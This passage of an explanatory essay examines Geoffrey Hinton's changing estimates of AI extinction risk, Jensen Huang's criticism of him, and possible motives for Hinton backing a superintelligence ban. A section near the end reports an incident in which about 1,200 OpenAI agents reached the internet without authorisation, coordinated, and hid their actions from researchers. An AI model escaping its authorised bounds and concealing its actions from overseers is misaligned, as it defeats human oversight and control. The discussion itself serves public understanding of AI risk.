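Hinton's risk estimates are rough and measure different things, so a change in the figures is not necessarily a change of mind, though journalists often treat it as one. In December 2024 he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would lead to human extinction within 30 years. Newspapers reported this as an increase from his earlier figure of 10%, but when the BBC asked whether his view had changed, he answered "Not really" before giving the range. In July 2025 he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%.

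He was less willing to name a figure in September 2026. He said on ABC Radio that experts were guessing, and that the honest range was well above 1% and well below 99%. Then on 21 October, an El País headline quoted him as saying, "I'm not a doomer. I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". Alpañés, who wrote the article, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026), had met him at a science festival in Tenerife.

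The 1% figure contradicts what Hinton had said five weeks earlier and what he told Channel 4 News the following month, that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind. He may have been answering a narrower question, or the newspaper may have shortened a longer answer. One headline is not enough evidence that he had cut his estimate by a factor of ten or more. Even if his estimate were 1%, that would hardly weaken his case, because a 1% chance of killing all of the about eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

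His view of the timing changed more clearly. In May 2023 he predicted, "without much confidence", that AI would overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. In September 2026 he said that most experts expected this within a decade, which fits his earlier range. But he had begun to give a much closer deadline for action. He told reporters in September that Congress had perhaps a year, and in October he told The Guardian that people had "a couple of years to adapt". By November he thought AI was close to improving itself without human help.

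These deadlines are consistent with superintelligence arriving in the 2030s, because governments need time to pass laws and train inspectors first. The deadlines also make Hinton an awkward ally for politicians who want to wait for more evidence.

### "All of his predictions have been wrong"

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said of Hinton on a New York Times podcast in September that "all of his predictions have been wrong". He called the estimate of 10% to 20% "not grounded on science".

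Huang had some grounds for the first complaint. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, and hospitals still employ radiologists. But the word "all" is unfair. Hinton told The Guardian that rogue agents communicating with one another had sounded like science fiction only a few years earlier, "and it's all happened". He also defended neural networks for decades while most of his field expected them to fail. Huang isn't neutral either, since Nvidia makes its money from chips and would sell fewer of them in a slowdown.

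Hinton and Huang disagree less about the estimate itself than it seems. Hinton had said on ABC Radio that such figures rest on instinct, and he told Huang in reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing.

The analogy works because the decision doesn't depend on the exact number. Most people would refuse to board at 1% too, so anyone who wants to carry on has to show that the risk is tiny, not just call the estimate unscientific. The analogy does leave out what people could lose by staying behind. A passenger can take the next bus, but a society that gives up superintelligence might also give up cures for diseases, a benefit Hinton expects from AI. His answer is partly that people who wait can still build the system later, whereas if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance".

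Huang also said on the podcast that laboratories that can't control their AI should not release it. This rule is weaker than Hinton's because it would still let them build and test a superintelligence, but neither man thinks a company should be free to release a system it can't control.

### What may have changed his mind

Hinton gave no reason at the launch for signing the October statement, so any account of his motives is an inference. He probably signed partly because it was narrower than the pause he had rejected. Under that pause, proposed in the letter of March 2023, developers would have stopped training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which would have halted much useful work. The October statement concerned only superintelligence. He could also want a ban while thinking that governments were unlikely to agree to one.

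His attitude to competition with China has also changed. In 2023 he cited China as a reason a pause was pointless. Siobhan Kennedy reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (November 2026) that he was not convinced by Anthropic's argument for continuing in case China gets there first. She placed him in the "slow it down, fast" camp, which is her phrase but is consistent with his support for Amodei's proposal. He might still predict that China would not stop on its own, which would be a good reason for him to support an international prohibition.

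The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-known possible cause of the change. According to the paper Hinton co-wrote, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation. Hinton told The Atlantic that the agents, which had been assigned to exploit a software flaw, had worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide their actions from the researchers. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of them after it had added safeguards.

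The attack can't explain why Hinton first supported a prohibition, because he had signed the October statement nine months earlier. It may explain why he later supported a particular bill and spoke so urgently that autumn. He brought up the attack when speaking on CNN and to The Atlantic, and The Guardian reported his remarks in the context of it. But his September statement for ControlAI doesn't refer to any incident. A simpler explanation for its timing is that ControlAI launched its bill that week and wanted his support, and he had no such bill to endorse in October 2025.

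When Hinton did discuss the attack, on CNN, he used it to argue for inspectors. This was reasonable, since outsiders might have noticed sooner that the agents had escaped, and a ban on superintelligence would not have covered agents so far below that level. By November he doubted that incidents on this scale would move governments to act. He said in TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* that it might take a serious incident before they regulate AI properly, although he thought there was still time.
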